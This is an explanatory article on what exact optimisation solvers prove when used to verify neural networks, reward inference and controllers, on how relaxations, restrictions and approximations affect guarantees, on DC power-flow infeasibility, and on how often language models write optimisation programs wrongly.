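# When exact solvers make learned systems safer and when they only look rigorous

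## What does an exact solver prove, and about what?

An exact solver is a program that searches a mathematical problem exhaustively and returns either the best answer or a proof that no answer exists. Operations researchers developed these programs for tasks like planning and scheduling. More recently, researchers have applied them to learned systems such as neural networks, reward functions inferred from human behaviour, and controllers trained to steer a machine. They are useful here because a proof can cover every input in a region, including those nobody thought to try, while a test checks only one. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) bases its case for formal verification on that limit of testing.

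The proof concerns a mathematical problem, though, and somebody had to build that problem out of a real system.

### What "optimal" means

An optimisation problem consists of variables (the quantities to choose), constraints (the rules a choice must obey) and an objective (the number to make as large or as small as possible). Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that "model" means a trained predictor in machine learning but the written-out problem in optimisation. A solver's proof is about a model in the optimisation sense.

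Take a survey aircraft with five mounts and a payload limit of 45 kilograms. A large instrument weighs 10 kilograms and is worth 5 points to the mission; a small one weighs 6 kilograms and is worth 4. Write x for the number of large instruments and y for the number of small ones:

maximise 5x + 4y
subject to x + y ≤ 5 and 10x + 6y ≤ 45, with x and y whole numbers of zero or more.

This is a small mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables (here, both) must be whole numbers.

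A reasonable rule of thumb is to load the most valuable instruments first. Four large ones weigh 40 kilograms, leave no room for anything else, and score 20. Loading the lightest instruments first fills the mounts with five small ones and also scores 20. But three large and two small instruments weigh 42 kilograms and score 23, so the agreement between the two heuristics doesn't show that 20 is the best possible score.

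A heuristic could also have found 23, but it could not have shown that no load scores higher. Exact solvers show this with branch and bound. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) traces the method to a 1960 paper by Land and Doig. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an easier problem that standard methods solve quickly. The best fractional load is 3.75 large instruments and 1.25 small ones, for 23.75 points. That load cannot be flown, but the easier problem also allows every whole-number load, so no whole-number load can score above 23.75.

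Next the solver splits the problem into two parts, one with at most three large instruments and one with at least four. Every real load falls into one of these parts, so the split excludes the fractional answer without excluding any real load. The solver then repeats both steps, bounding and splitting, on each part.

| Part of the problem | Best fractional load | Score | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|---|
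| All loads | 3.75 large, 1.25 small | 23.75 | Splits on large instruments |
| At most 3 large | 3 large, 2 small | 23 | Keeps it as the best real load so far |
| At least 4 large | 4 large, 0.83 small | 23.33 | Splits on small instruments, since 23.33 is above 23 |
| At least 4 large, no small | 4.5 large | 22.5 | Discards the part, which cannot beat 23 |
| At least 4 large, at least 1 small | None (46 kg or more) | – | Discards the part, which contains no load at all |

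Nothing remains open, so 23 is the global optimum: no permitted choice anywhere in the problem does better. (A cleverer solver would have skipped the last two rows. Scores here are whole numbers, and a ceiling of 23.33 leaves no room for 24.)

If the user had stopped the solver after the third row, it would already have found a feasible load worth 23 and proved that no load is worth more than 23.33. The difference between those two numbers is the optimality gap, and a heuristic on its own supplies only the lower number. In practice, "optimal" usually means "optimal to within a small gap". Hoen and Gleixner put the default relative gaps of commercial solvers between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

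The proof of optimality depends on what the solver discards. The solver can split on any fractional variable and visit the resulting parts of the search space in any order, and the result will still be correct. But if it discards a part that contains a better answer than the one it returns, the claim of optimality is false, and nothing in the final answer reveals the error.

Exact solvers can take a long time. Many problems that matter for learned systems are NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve them quickly, and the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Solvers do better in practice than the theory suggests. According to Vidal and Ferry, the best MILP solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined.

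### From a safety question to a maximum

Safety claims usually have the form "for every allowed input, the output stays within the limit". Since nobody can check infinitely many inputs one at a time, the standard method is to look for the input that gives the worst output.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give the usual form. A network N turns an input x into a list of outputs y = N(x). The allowed inputs form a box X, with a lower and an upper limit on each input. The property to prove is a linear inequality a·y ≤ d, for instance "the commanded speed is at most d". Define the maximum violation as

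v* = max over all x in X of (a·y − d), where y = N(x).

If v* is zero or less, even the worst input respects the limit, so every input does. If v* is positive, the input that attains it is a counterexample. Other papers solve the same problem in a different form. Some flip the sign and minimize, as in *E-Globe* (2026), and others use a solver to check whether any violating input exists and count "no solution" as the proof.

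On the survey aircraft, a heuristic that stops at 20 wastes three points, but a heuristic that searches for the worst input to a network can lead to the wrong verdict. If the largest value it finds is −0.3, the true maximum might be −0.3 or it might be +2, and the two cases call for opposite verdicts. Most attacks on neural networks are heuristics of this kind, following the network's gradient uphill from some starting point. Vidal and Ferry state that a failed attack proves nothing, and they add that attacks can work badly on awkwardly shaped search spaces and so make a network look more robust than it is.

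However, proving safety doesn't require the exact value of v*, only an upper bound that is zero or less. For example, a network might take an input x between 0 and 1, compute x and 1 − x in its two hidden units, and output their sum, which is always 1. If the limit is 1.6, the true maximum violation is −0.6 and the network is safe. A quick verifier that bounds each unit separately gets a maximum of 1 for each, so its upper bound is 2 on the output and 0.4 on v*. From that bound alone, we can't tell whether the network can break the limit or the bound is just loose.

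Splitting the input range at 0.5 helps here as well. When x is at most 0.5, the first unit reaches at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5 and the upper bound drops to −0.1. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Both halves are therefore safe, and so is the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes current verifiers as combining fast bounds, which may be too loose on their own, with branch and bound, which tightens them until every part is either proved or yields a counterexample.

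*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says that the most important way to classify verifiers, from a safety perspective, is by whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property. The quick verifier in the toy example is sound but not complete. It raised a false alarm, which wastes time but does not put an unsafe network into service.

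Existing tools differ in both soundness and completeness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 of them. One entrant, SuperSimple, is sound but incomplete. It tries a quick attack, then computes bounds without splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives a result. Another, SobolBox, samples the network's outputs, searches around the extremes, and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

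A complete solver is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time, and it can need a lot. Kaulen ran the competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 2,994 unanswered. For the worst of the six networks, it left 14.33% unanswered.

A reported violation is also easier for an outsider to check than a verdict that no violation exists, because it comes with an input that anyone can replay on the network. Ladner and colleagues generally don't know the true answers to the competition's questions, so when tools disagree, they require the tool that reports a violation to produce a counterexample that works.

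### The chain from system to verdict

A solver never touches the system that people care about. Between the two lies a chain:

real system → model → reformulation → solver run → verdict → running system

One example is ACAS Xu, a long-standing test case made up of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. The real system is the encounter itself, with its aircraft, sensors and pilots. The model reduces the encounter to five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft, and reduces "safe" to ten written properties of the network's five outputs. The reformulation expresses the network and property in a form the solver can process, such as linear constraints with 0-1 variables. The solver then runs, and someone reads its output and records a verdict, such as that property 3 holds for network 12. Finally, an aircraft's computer runs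 the network using its own number format and hardware.

The solver proves only that its answer is correct for the reformulated problem. It shows that the constraints have no solution, or that the objective cannot exceed the reported value.

Every other link needs its own argument. The five numbers cannot describe an encounter with a third aircraft. The ten properties may leave out a dangerous manoeuvre. A reformulation may have dropped some inputs that the model allowed, so that the solver never checked them. A reader may mistake "no counterexample before the time limit" for "safe". And the network on the aircraft may not compute the same function as the network in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes the theoretical network from its deployments and gives an example in which malicious behaviour appears only in one deployment environment.

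Dong (2026) takes a similar position on optimisation in general in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "the reported guarantee must correspond to the part actually solved". Dong also points out that many of the numbers in an optimisation problem are estimates that the solver treats as exact, so even a perfect solver can produce a poor decision. Dong wants benchmarks to list the sources of error separately, including wrong coefficients, loose relaxations, the optimality gap and drift in execution. An exact solver routinely reports only the optimality gap, and the other errors go unnoticed unless someone checks for them.

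### Three fields that rely on exact solvers

The most studied property in neural network verification is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. VNN-COMP 2026 included 3,618 questions about 553 networks, with between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. Size remains the main obstacle. Vidal and Ferry find that pure MILP formulations reach their limits at a few thousand neurons of the common ReLU type, and that most deployed networks are far beyond what people can fully verify. The leading tools therefore combine fast bounds with branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN keeps its mixed-integer formulation for the smaller networks.

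A reward function assigns a score to each action in each situation, and an ordinary learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward function that explains them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Ng and Russell's work of 2000, which aimed to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. In Dong's version, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the constraints require the expert's action to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, with a penalty for each shortfall. A solver can find the global optimum of that problem, but it is much less clear whether it has found the expert's actual reward, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference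 using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

A controller reads the state of a machine and chooses the next command, and its designer wants a guarantee that the machine will settle at a target state. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which, like height in a bowl, is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Researchers now train neural networks as Lyapunov functions, but training penalises violations only at sampled states, so someone still has to verify the conditions over the whole domain, as *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) cuts the state space into boxes and uses a solver to find an upper bound on the function's change over one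 step from any state in each box. If the bound is below zero, the function decreases from every state in that box. The paper leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease shrinks towards zero and is numerically hard to verify, and it assumes the equations of motion are known.

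## Which changes to a problem keep a guarantee valid?

Branch and bound depends on changing the problem. The survey aircraft could not carry the fractional load, but that load's score of 23.75 was still a valid upper bound on the score of every load it could carry. People also change problems when preparing them for a solver, and these changes likewise tend to keep some answers valid but not others.

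### Four kinds of reformulation

A reformulation replaces one optimisation problem with another that should answer the same question. For example, suppose a controller reads a sensor value x between 0 and 10 and outputs y = 10x − x², which peaks at 25 when x is 5. An engineer who doesn't know the peak wants to prove that the output never exceeds some limit, and could reformulate the problem in any of four ways.

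An *exact reformulation* has the same answer as the original problem, and its solutions can be converted back into solutions of the original. Substituting u = x − 5 turns the output into 25 − u², with u between −5 and 5. The maximum is still 25, at u = 0, which corresponds to x = 5.

A *relaxation* allows every original solution and possibly more. The curve 10x − x² never rises above the lines 16 + 2x and 36 − 2x, because the gaps, (x − 4)² and (x − 6)², cannot be negative. The engineer can therefore drop the curve and let y be anything on or below both lines, which leaves only linear constraints. The lines cross at x = 5 and y = 26, so the maximum rises to 26, a value the controller never outputs.

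A *restriction* allows only some of the original solutions. If the engineer considers only x = 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the maximum is 24, at x = 4 and x = 6.

The solution set of an *approximation* neither contains the original solution set nor lies inside it. Suppose the engineer joins those six points with straight lines, which run up to 1 below the curve, and then raises the lines by 0.5 to split the error. The new function can be too high or too low by up to 0.5, and its maximum is 24.5.

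Here is what an exact solver would report about each version, for four different limits:

| Version | Largest output | Limit 26.5 | Limit 25.2 | Limit 24.8 | Limit 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or exact reformulation | 25 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Relaxation | 26 | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Restriction | 24 | Safe | Safe | Safe (wrong) | Unsafe |
| Approximation | 24.5 | Safe | Safe | Safe (wrong) | Unsafe |

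Each wrong verdict in this table is a correct answer about the rewritten problem.

### The direction rule

A relaxed problem contains every violation in the original problem and possibly some false ones. So if a solver proves that the relaxed problem has no violations, the original has none either. But a violation found in the relaxed problem may not exist in the original. For example, when the limit is 25.2, the solver finds a violation at x = 5 with an output of 26, but the controller's actual output there is 25, which is within the limit.

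With a restriction, by contrast, a counterexample carries over to the original problem, but a proof of safety doesn't. Every violation in the restricted problem is also a violation in the original, but the original may have others. For example, none of the six chosen inputs breaks the limit of 24.8, but x = 5 does.

An exact reformulation carries over both verdicts, and an approximation of unknown error carries over neither.

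The rule also applies when someone is looking for a good plan instead of a violation, though it is easy to get backwards. Extra solutions are harmless in a proof of safety, but in planning they are dangerous, because the solver may pick a plan that breaks a real constraint. What stays the same is that anything a solver *finds* carries over from a restriction, and any claim that *nothing exists* carries over from a relaxation. (The ceiling of 23.75 on the aircraft's score was of the second sort: no load scores more.)

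Real problems usually go through several changes in a row. If every change is a relaxation, the result is also a relaxation, so a proof about the final problem still holds for the original. Combining a relaxation with a restriction can invalidate the proof. If the engineer replaces the curve by the two straight lines and then considers only the six even inputs, the maximum comes out at 24, and the solver again reports that the limit of 24.8 is safe. The first step was a valid relaxation, but the guarantee is lost because the second step leaves out inputs.

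Operations researchers have a formal classification of such changes, though it divides them up differently. Liberti (2009), in *Reformulations in mathematical programming*, noted that researchers used reformulations everywhere but had never studied them in one framework, and proposed four classes:

- An *opt-reformulation* preserves all local and global optima. It comes with a function that turns solutions of the new problem into solutions of the old one.
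- A *narrowing* preserves at least one global optimum. It is useful when a problem has so many equivalent best solutions that they slow the search down.
- A *relaxation* has a strictly larger set of feasible solutions, and Liberti proves that its optimum bounds the original one.
- An *approximation* belongs to a sequence of problems that converges to one of the other kinds. Nothing in the definition says how far along the sequence it must be, so its solutions can be arbitrarily far from the optimum, although Liberti adds that they are good in practice.

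This list doesn't include restriction. The closest class is narrowing, which may also remove solutions but must keep at least one best solution. Limiting the controller problem to whole numbers from 0 to 10 would be a narrowing because it keeps x = 5, but limiting it to even numbers would not. This difference matters a lot for safety questions, because the verdict stays correct for every limit if a change keeps at least one worst case.

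The formal definition of a narrowing requires every best solution of the new problem to lead back to a best solution of the old one. A new problem with no solutions meets that requirement trivially, even if the old one had some. Many verifiers count "no solution" as proof of safety, so anyone who uses a narrowing with such a verifier also has to show that it keeps at least one violation whenever the original problem has any.

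### The margin rule

An approximation becomes useful again once somebody has bounded its error. Suppose the simplified output g(x) stays within δ of the true output f(x) for every allowed x, and let M be the largest value of g. Then

f(x) ≤ g(x) + δ ≤ M + δ for every allowed x.

If M + δ is no higher than the limit, the original is safe, because adding δ in effect turns the approximation into a relaxation. By the same reasoning, a counterexample that breaks the limit by more than δ in the simplified problem also breaks it in the original.

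For the controller, M is 24.5 and δ is 0.5. The proofs at 26.5 and 25.2 have margins of 2 and 0.7, so they remain valid. The false proof at 24.8 has a margin of 0.3, so the rule rejects it.

The bound has to hold for every allowed input, and measuring the error on a sample doesn't establish that. Before the engineer raised the straight lines by 0.5, they matched the controller exactly at all six sampled points, but the error between those points reached 1. The rule also requires the simplification to leave the set of allowed inputs unchanged. If it removed some inputs, no margin on the output can make up for the missing ones.

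### Why only some answers can be replayed

Running a counterexample on the original system shows whether it is a false alarm, however bad the reformulation that produced it. The false alarm at 25.2 can be dismissed by calculating 10 × 5 − 5² = 25. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) search a pruned network for adversarial inputs and run each candidate on the original network.

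A failed replay shows only that this candidate was false, and the system may still be unsafe. The usual next step is to tighten the relaxation and solve again. In the example, adding the constraint y ≤ 25, the tangent to the curve at x = 5, removes the false candidate and proves the limit of 25.2.

When a solver concludes that no violation exists, it gives no input that could be run to check the claim. More test runs on the original problem can refute the claim but never confirm it. A certificate (a record of the solver's steps that a simpler program can check) can confirm that those steps were valid for the rewritten problem. Someone still has to prove that the rewritten problem contains every violation in the original.

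A reformulation that removes genuine violations is more dangerous than one that adds false ones, and the error is harder to notice because the solver reports "safe" and there is nothing to replay. When a reformulation adds false violations, someone finds the error by replaying one that the solver reports.

### A proven optimum that never works

Power grids are a well-documented case where every solution of a simplified model fails in the full model. In the optimal power flow problem, grid operators decide, often every 5 to 15 minutes, how much each generator should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading the lines.

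In its full form, the AC (alternating current) version, the problem tracks four quantities at each node of the grid: the size of the voltage, its phase angle, the active power that does useful work, and the reactive power that flows back and forth and supports the voltage. The equations multiply voltages by sines and cosines of angle differences, which makes a global optimum hard to find. Markets therefore use what they call the DC version, which is a linear simplification of the same alternating-current grid. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, lists the approximations behind it:

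- The resistance of a line is small compared with its reactance, its opposition to changes in current.
- Angle differences between neighbouring nodes are small, usually under 30 degrees, so the sine is close to the angle and the cosine close to 1.
- Voltages are close to their nominal value.
- Reactive flows are much smaller than active ones.

Each of these simplifications is reasonable on a transmission grid, and together they give a problem that a solver can quickly solve to proven optimality. But the DC version is an approximation and "not a relaxation", as *Comparative Evaluation of SDP, SOCP, and QC Convex Relaxations* (2026) points out, so under the direction rule none of its answers carry over to the original problem.

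Baker proved that no set of generator outputs is feasible in both the DC and AC versions of the problem. The theorem needs only mild assumptions: demand at each node is fixed, power flows on at least one line, the network matrix is symmetric, and line resistances and reactances are positive. The proof adds up the power balance over all nodes. In the DC version, all the power that enters a line comes out the other end, so the flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. In the AC version, resistance turns some of the power into heat, so total generation must exceed total demand.

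Baker also ran both versions 5,000 times on a 14-node test grid under varying demand, and the gap in generation grew as demand rose. Electricity follows physical laws regardless of the plan, so too little generation causes a brownout or an outage.

In practice, the losses are always covered, usually by one large generator that produces the difference. Baker argues that this isn't enough, because the voltages and angles of the DC solution still don't satisfy the AC equations. This part of the argument is weaker because it treats every conductance term in a node's balance equation as positive. In the standard equations, a node's own term has the opposite sign to its neighbours' terms and can cancel them. The argument from losses doesn't depend on that assumption.

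The margin rule explains why such a good approximation can fail every time. A planner could allow for error in a line limit by leaving spare capacity on the line, and researchers have worked out how much is needed. Dvijotham and Molzahn, in *Error Bounds on the DC Power Flow Approximation*, use a convex relaxation to bound the error. *Synchronized states of power grids and oscillator networks by convex optimization* (2024) proves a bound for the flow on each line of a linear model. It also compares its overall error bounds with the true error in a million random cases on a 30-node grid, where the sharper bound appears tight. An equation such as "generation equals demand plus losses" has no room for a margin, so even a tiny error violates it.

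Operators therefore repair the plan before using it. They run an AC power-flow calculation to work out the voltages and flows that the planned generator outputs would produce. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that when this calculation finds no workable state, operators override some of the market's decisions by hand, typically at higher cost. *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (Van Boven and Baker, 2025) reports that US operators also shift power between regions, switch lines, adjust transformers and other equipment, or solve the DC problem again with tighter constraints.

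California's grid operator automated a loop of this kind. As California ISO's *AC Power Flow under Convergence Bidding* (2010) describes it, the software optimises the linear model, replays the result in an AC calculation, adds a linear constraint for each overloaded line, and repeats until no overloads remain or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If the AC calculation fails, the software switches to a DC one for that round, and the check then shares the simplification it was supposed to test. (It also adds constraints at the nodes that caused the failure, and in the operator's tests this got the AC calculation working again in the second round.)

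How well repair works depends a lot on how much the operator may change. Van Boven and Baker drew 10,000 demand patterns for each of three test grids and ran a plain AC calculation on the DC plans. The results met the voltage and reactive-power limits in 4.5% of cases on the 14-node grid and in none on the 57-node and 300-node grids. Their method keeps the market's generator outputs but lets the voltage at some generators move away from its setting to fix voltages elsewhere. It raised the share to 54.2% on the 14-node grid and 72.5% on the 57-node grid, but the share on the 300-node grid remained zero.

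In *Towards AC Feasibility of DCOPF Dispatch*, Boateng, Bent and colleagues accept Baker's theorem but object that it doesn't address how easily operators can restore a usable state. They spread the losses over all generators with spare capacity and let the voltage vary at generators that hit their reactive limits. At the standard demand level, this restored full feasibility on nine of ten test grids. On the largest, with 13,659 nodes, the plain calculation broke 1,215 reactive-power limits and 68 line limits, while the repaired plan broke none. The repair took 7,170 seconds, compared with 127 seconds to solve the full AC problem directly.

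Repair also changes the dispatch set by the market. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, looked for the smallest repair by holding as many generators as possible at their planned output and re-optimising the rest under the AC equations. On average, the repair changed the output of generators with 15.6% of total capacity and raised the cost by 1.10%. They ranked which generators to adjust heuristically, so the minimum share of capacity may be somewhat lower.

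They also tested two genuine relaxations of the AC problem. A relaxation's optimal cost is a valid lower bound on the cost of any workable plan, but the plans from these two needed even more adjustment than the DC plans, with 17.2% and 16.9% of capacity moving. This is what the direction rule predicts. Even plans from the full AC problem needed 6.1% of capacity to move when it was solved to a looser numerical tolerance.

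Johnson and Shin conclude that operators should run markets on the AC problem directly. Once the generators to switch on have been chosen, local solvers can now handle a grid of 78,484 nodes in about 16 seconds on a graphics processor. A local solver doesn't prove that its solution is globally optimal, so the operator would give up a proven optimum. But that optimum is for the wrong equations, and the local solver would give a usable solution to the right ones.

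Researchers use restrictions when they also want a guarantee. *Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasible Sets* (2018) constructs a convex region of power injections in which every point has an AC solution that respects the operating limits. *Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics* (2026) uses linear inequalities to define a region with the same guarantee, and allows for uncertain reactive demand. An exact solver can search such a region and return a plan that works in the full AC model, though a cheaper plan may lie outside the region.

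## How often is the problem written down wrongly in the first place?

The rules for changing a problem assume that the first written version is right. If it isn't, an exact reformulation preserves the mistake, and the solver proves that its answer is optimal for the wrong problem.

Specialists used to write problems down for solvers. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by Gurobi, the maker of a commercial solver, in which 81% of the surveyed users held advanced degrees. Language models increasingly do this work instead. They read a description in words and write a program that sets up the variables, constraints and objective, calls a solver and prints the result. Researchers have measured how often the result is right on thousands of problems, but most of these are business problems such as production planning and delivery routes,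 so the rates are only a rough guide to safety questions.

### A wrong program can run without a warning

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors from semantic ones. A syntactic error makes the program crash or the solver report that no solution exists, so the user can see that something went wrong. With a semantic error, the program runs and returns a value, but its constraints or objective don't match the problem description.

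Take the survey aircraft again, with its five mounts and its payload limit of 45 kilograms. Suppose a language model writes the program but leaves out the payload limit:

maximise 5x + 4y
subject to x + y ≤ 5, with x and y whole numbers of zero or more.

The solver returns five large instruments, a score of 25 and the status "optimal". The plan looks sensible, since it fills every mount, but it weighs 50 kilograms. The solver has no way to warn anyone, because the number 45 appears nowhere in the problem it received. Other slips produce the same status:

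| Mistake in the program | Load returned | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 large, 2 small | 23 | Optimal |
| Payload limit missing | 5 large | 25 | Optimal |
| Payload limit written with ≥ instead of ≤ | 5 large | 25 | Optimal |
| Mount limit missing | 7 small | 28 | Optimal |
| Whole-number variables left continuous | 3.75 large, 1.25 small | 23.75 | Optimal |

Language models make mistakes like these regularly. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) inspected programs written by a 20-billion-parameter model and found that it swapped the signs of inflows and outflows, left out capacity limits, and required whole numbers where the description didn't. *OptArgus* (2026) also lists minimising what the user wanted to maximise as a type of error.

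By the direction rule, a missing constraint (a relaxation) is dangerous in planning and an extra one (a restriction) is dangerous in a safety proof. Extra constraints are common. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the mathematics and the code that language models had written for the same problem. Among the 951 pairs it analysed constraint by constraint, the code had a constraint that the mathematics lacked in 546, and the mathematics had one that the code lacked in 415.

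Contradictory constraints are also harder to notice in safety verification than in planning. *SemOPT* counts "no solution" as a visible failure, which is correct for a delivery schedule. But if a verifier counts "no solution" as proof of safety, a program with two contradictory constraints would appear to prove any property.

### Measured error rates

In most benchmarks, the evaluator runs the program and counts it as right if its optimal value matches a reference answer to within a tiny tolerance.

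*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 general-purpose language models on 561 tasks. The models wrote 6,171 programs, and the solver reported "optimal" for 4,602 of them, but 338 of those had the wrong value. So a user who saw "optimal" had about a 7% chance of looking at a wrong answer, even by this lenient test. The other 1,569 programs failed in ways that a user could at least notice.

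| Benchmark | Problems | Writer | Solver-ready | Right value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT, cleaned | 289 before cleaning | GPT-4o, plain prompt (Xiao and colleagues) | – | 61.2% |
| IndustryOR, cleaned | 100 before cleaning | GPT-4o, plain prompt (Xiao and colleagues) | – | 38.1% |
| IndustryOR, corrected separately | 100 before correction | OptiMind, with hints and five attempts (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | – | 78.5% |
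| Twelve benchmarks combined | 3,034 | Six Qwen2.5 models, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues) | 67.1% | 27.1% |
| EfficientOpt | 561 | Average of 11 models (Li, Huang and colleagues) | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| EfficientOpt | 561 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 (Li, Huang and colleagues) | – | 91.3% |

("Solver-ready" means that the solver reported an optimum on EfficientOpt, and that the code yielded a formulation on the twelve combined benchmarks.)

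The rates depend heavily on which language model writes the program, and the Qwen2.5 models are old and small. The rates also depend on the task. On EfficientOpt, the 11 models together got 93.9% right on problems that split into independent parts, but 27.3% on the five tasks designed for a technique that adds variables during the search. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists a best result of 31.1% on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 hand-checked retail problems in which many constraints interact. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports that, on problems of this kind, the share of programs that a solver accepts can exceed the share that are right by as much as 90 percentage points. *NLData2Opt* (2026), whose tasks also require working out or forecasting some of the numbers from data, likewise finds fewer correct values than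 programs that compile.

### The reference answers are often wrong too

For their 2025 survey, Xiao and colleagues asked 11 experts to look for errors in seven benchmarks, and at least three experts checked each error. At least 26.4% of the problems in NL4OPT were faulty, and at least 54% in IndustryOR. Some descriptions allowed unlimited profit, some had parameters that made the problem unsolvable, and some came with a wrong answer.

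Zhang, Chen and colleagues reviewed three benchmarks four times over a month and concluded that 50% of IndustryOR, 51% of Mamo-Complex and 41% of OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The earlier audit's figure was similar for IndustryOR but lower for Mamo-Complex, where it found errors in at least 23.7%. Part of the difference may be that Zhang, Chen and colleagues also counted problems that needed clarification, since an ambiguous description can still have a defensible reference answer.

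Li and Hai checked NL4OPT mechanically. The dataset includes a reference answer and a written-out formulation for each problem, so they solved each formulation and compared the result with the reference answer. In 18 of 207 problems, the formulation didn't give the reference answer, whether or not the variables had to be whole numbers.

These errors can change a score a lot. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues corrected their three benchmarks, the same language model with the same prompting scored 70–90% instead of 40–60%. The faulty answers had made the model look worse than it was, although *Large Language Models as Optimizers* calls the published accuracies "optimistic upper bounds" because of such faults. Faulty answers can also raise a score, when a wrong program happens to match a wrong answer. Some teams now correct the test sets first, as *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) did for NL4OPT and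 IndustryOR, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

### Why a matching value isn't enough

Even with perfect reference answers, value matching has a flaw. Consider two problems with x and y both at least zero:

A: maximise x + y subject to x ≤ 1 and y = 0
B: maximise x + y subject to x = 0 and y ≤ 1

Problems A and B both have an optimal value of 1. But the best solution of A, x = 1 and y = 0, is not allowed in B, and the best solution of B is not allowed in A. If x stood for braking and y for accelerating, the two solutions would be opposite actions.

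Two equivalent problems can also have different optimal values. For example, doubling an objective doubles the optimal value without changing which solution is best. *SOVER* (2026) therefore defines equivalence by requiring a mapping that takes the best solutions of one problem onto the best solutions of the other.

Li and Hai measured how often value matching misses a known error. They planted one mistake at a time in 326 correct formulations, and 23.8% of the 5,545 faulty versions still had the correct optimal value. For omitted constraints, 42% did, because leaving out a constraint doesn't change the optimal value when the best solution satisfies it anyway. Natural errors may come in a different mix from the planted ones, but the "right value" column above must include some wrong programs.

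Scoring rules can also hide formulation errors. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) counts a program as right if its value matches the reference answer either with or without whole-number requirements, so its scores cannot show whether a program wrongly allowed fractional values for a whole-number variable.

### Checking equivalence through a mapping

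*EquivaMap* (2025) compares solutions rather than values. A language model proposes a formula that converts the new formulation's variables into the reference's. A solver then finds the best solution of the new formulation, the formula converts it, and a program checks whether the result is feasible and optimal in the reference. This check still works when the new formulation doubles the objective, and it separates A from B unless the formula swaps x and y.

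The check covers only one set of data, though. Suppose the aircraft's payload limit is 50 kilograms on the day of the test. Five large instruments weigh exactly that much, so the program that omits the limit still returns the right load and the right score of 25, and it passes both checks. The next day the limit is back to 45, and the same program overloads the aircraft.

Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, look for a proof that covers every possible set of data. For two minimisation problems, their definition requires:

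- a forward map F that turns every feasible solution of the reference into a feasible solution of the new formulation
- a backward map B that does the reverse
- a strictly increasing function h such that new(F(x)) = h(old(x)) and new(x′) = h(old(B(x′))), where "old" and "new" are the two objectives.

These conditions guarantee that B converts a best solution x′ of the new formulation into a best solution of the reference. Suppose some x were better than B(x′), so that old(x) < old(B(x′)). Then new(F(x)) = h(old(x)) < h(old(B(x′))) = new(x′), and x′ would not be a best solution. The aircraft program without a payload limit fails the second condition because some of its loads are too heavy to convert back into permitted ones.

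In FLARE, a language model translates both formulations into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and tries to prove them equivalent. Robbins and colleagues tested it on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of them not equivalent. Comparing values wrongly accepted 7 of those 12, EquivaMap accepted 5, and FLARE accepted none. FLARE also proved all 42 valid pairs equivalent, at an average cost of $1.18 per pair and in about seven minutes each. EquivaMap rejected some valid pairs because it considers only linear mappings.

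The same team examined constraints and reformulations that earlier AI systems had proposed and that had passed tests on particular data. Nine were invalid or needed an unstated assumption. One constraint, meant to speed up the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities, banned three-city loops through the first city. This is harmless with four or more cities, but with three the only possible tour is such a loop, so the constraint leaves no solution.

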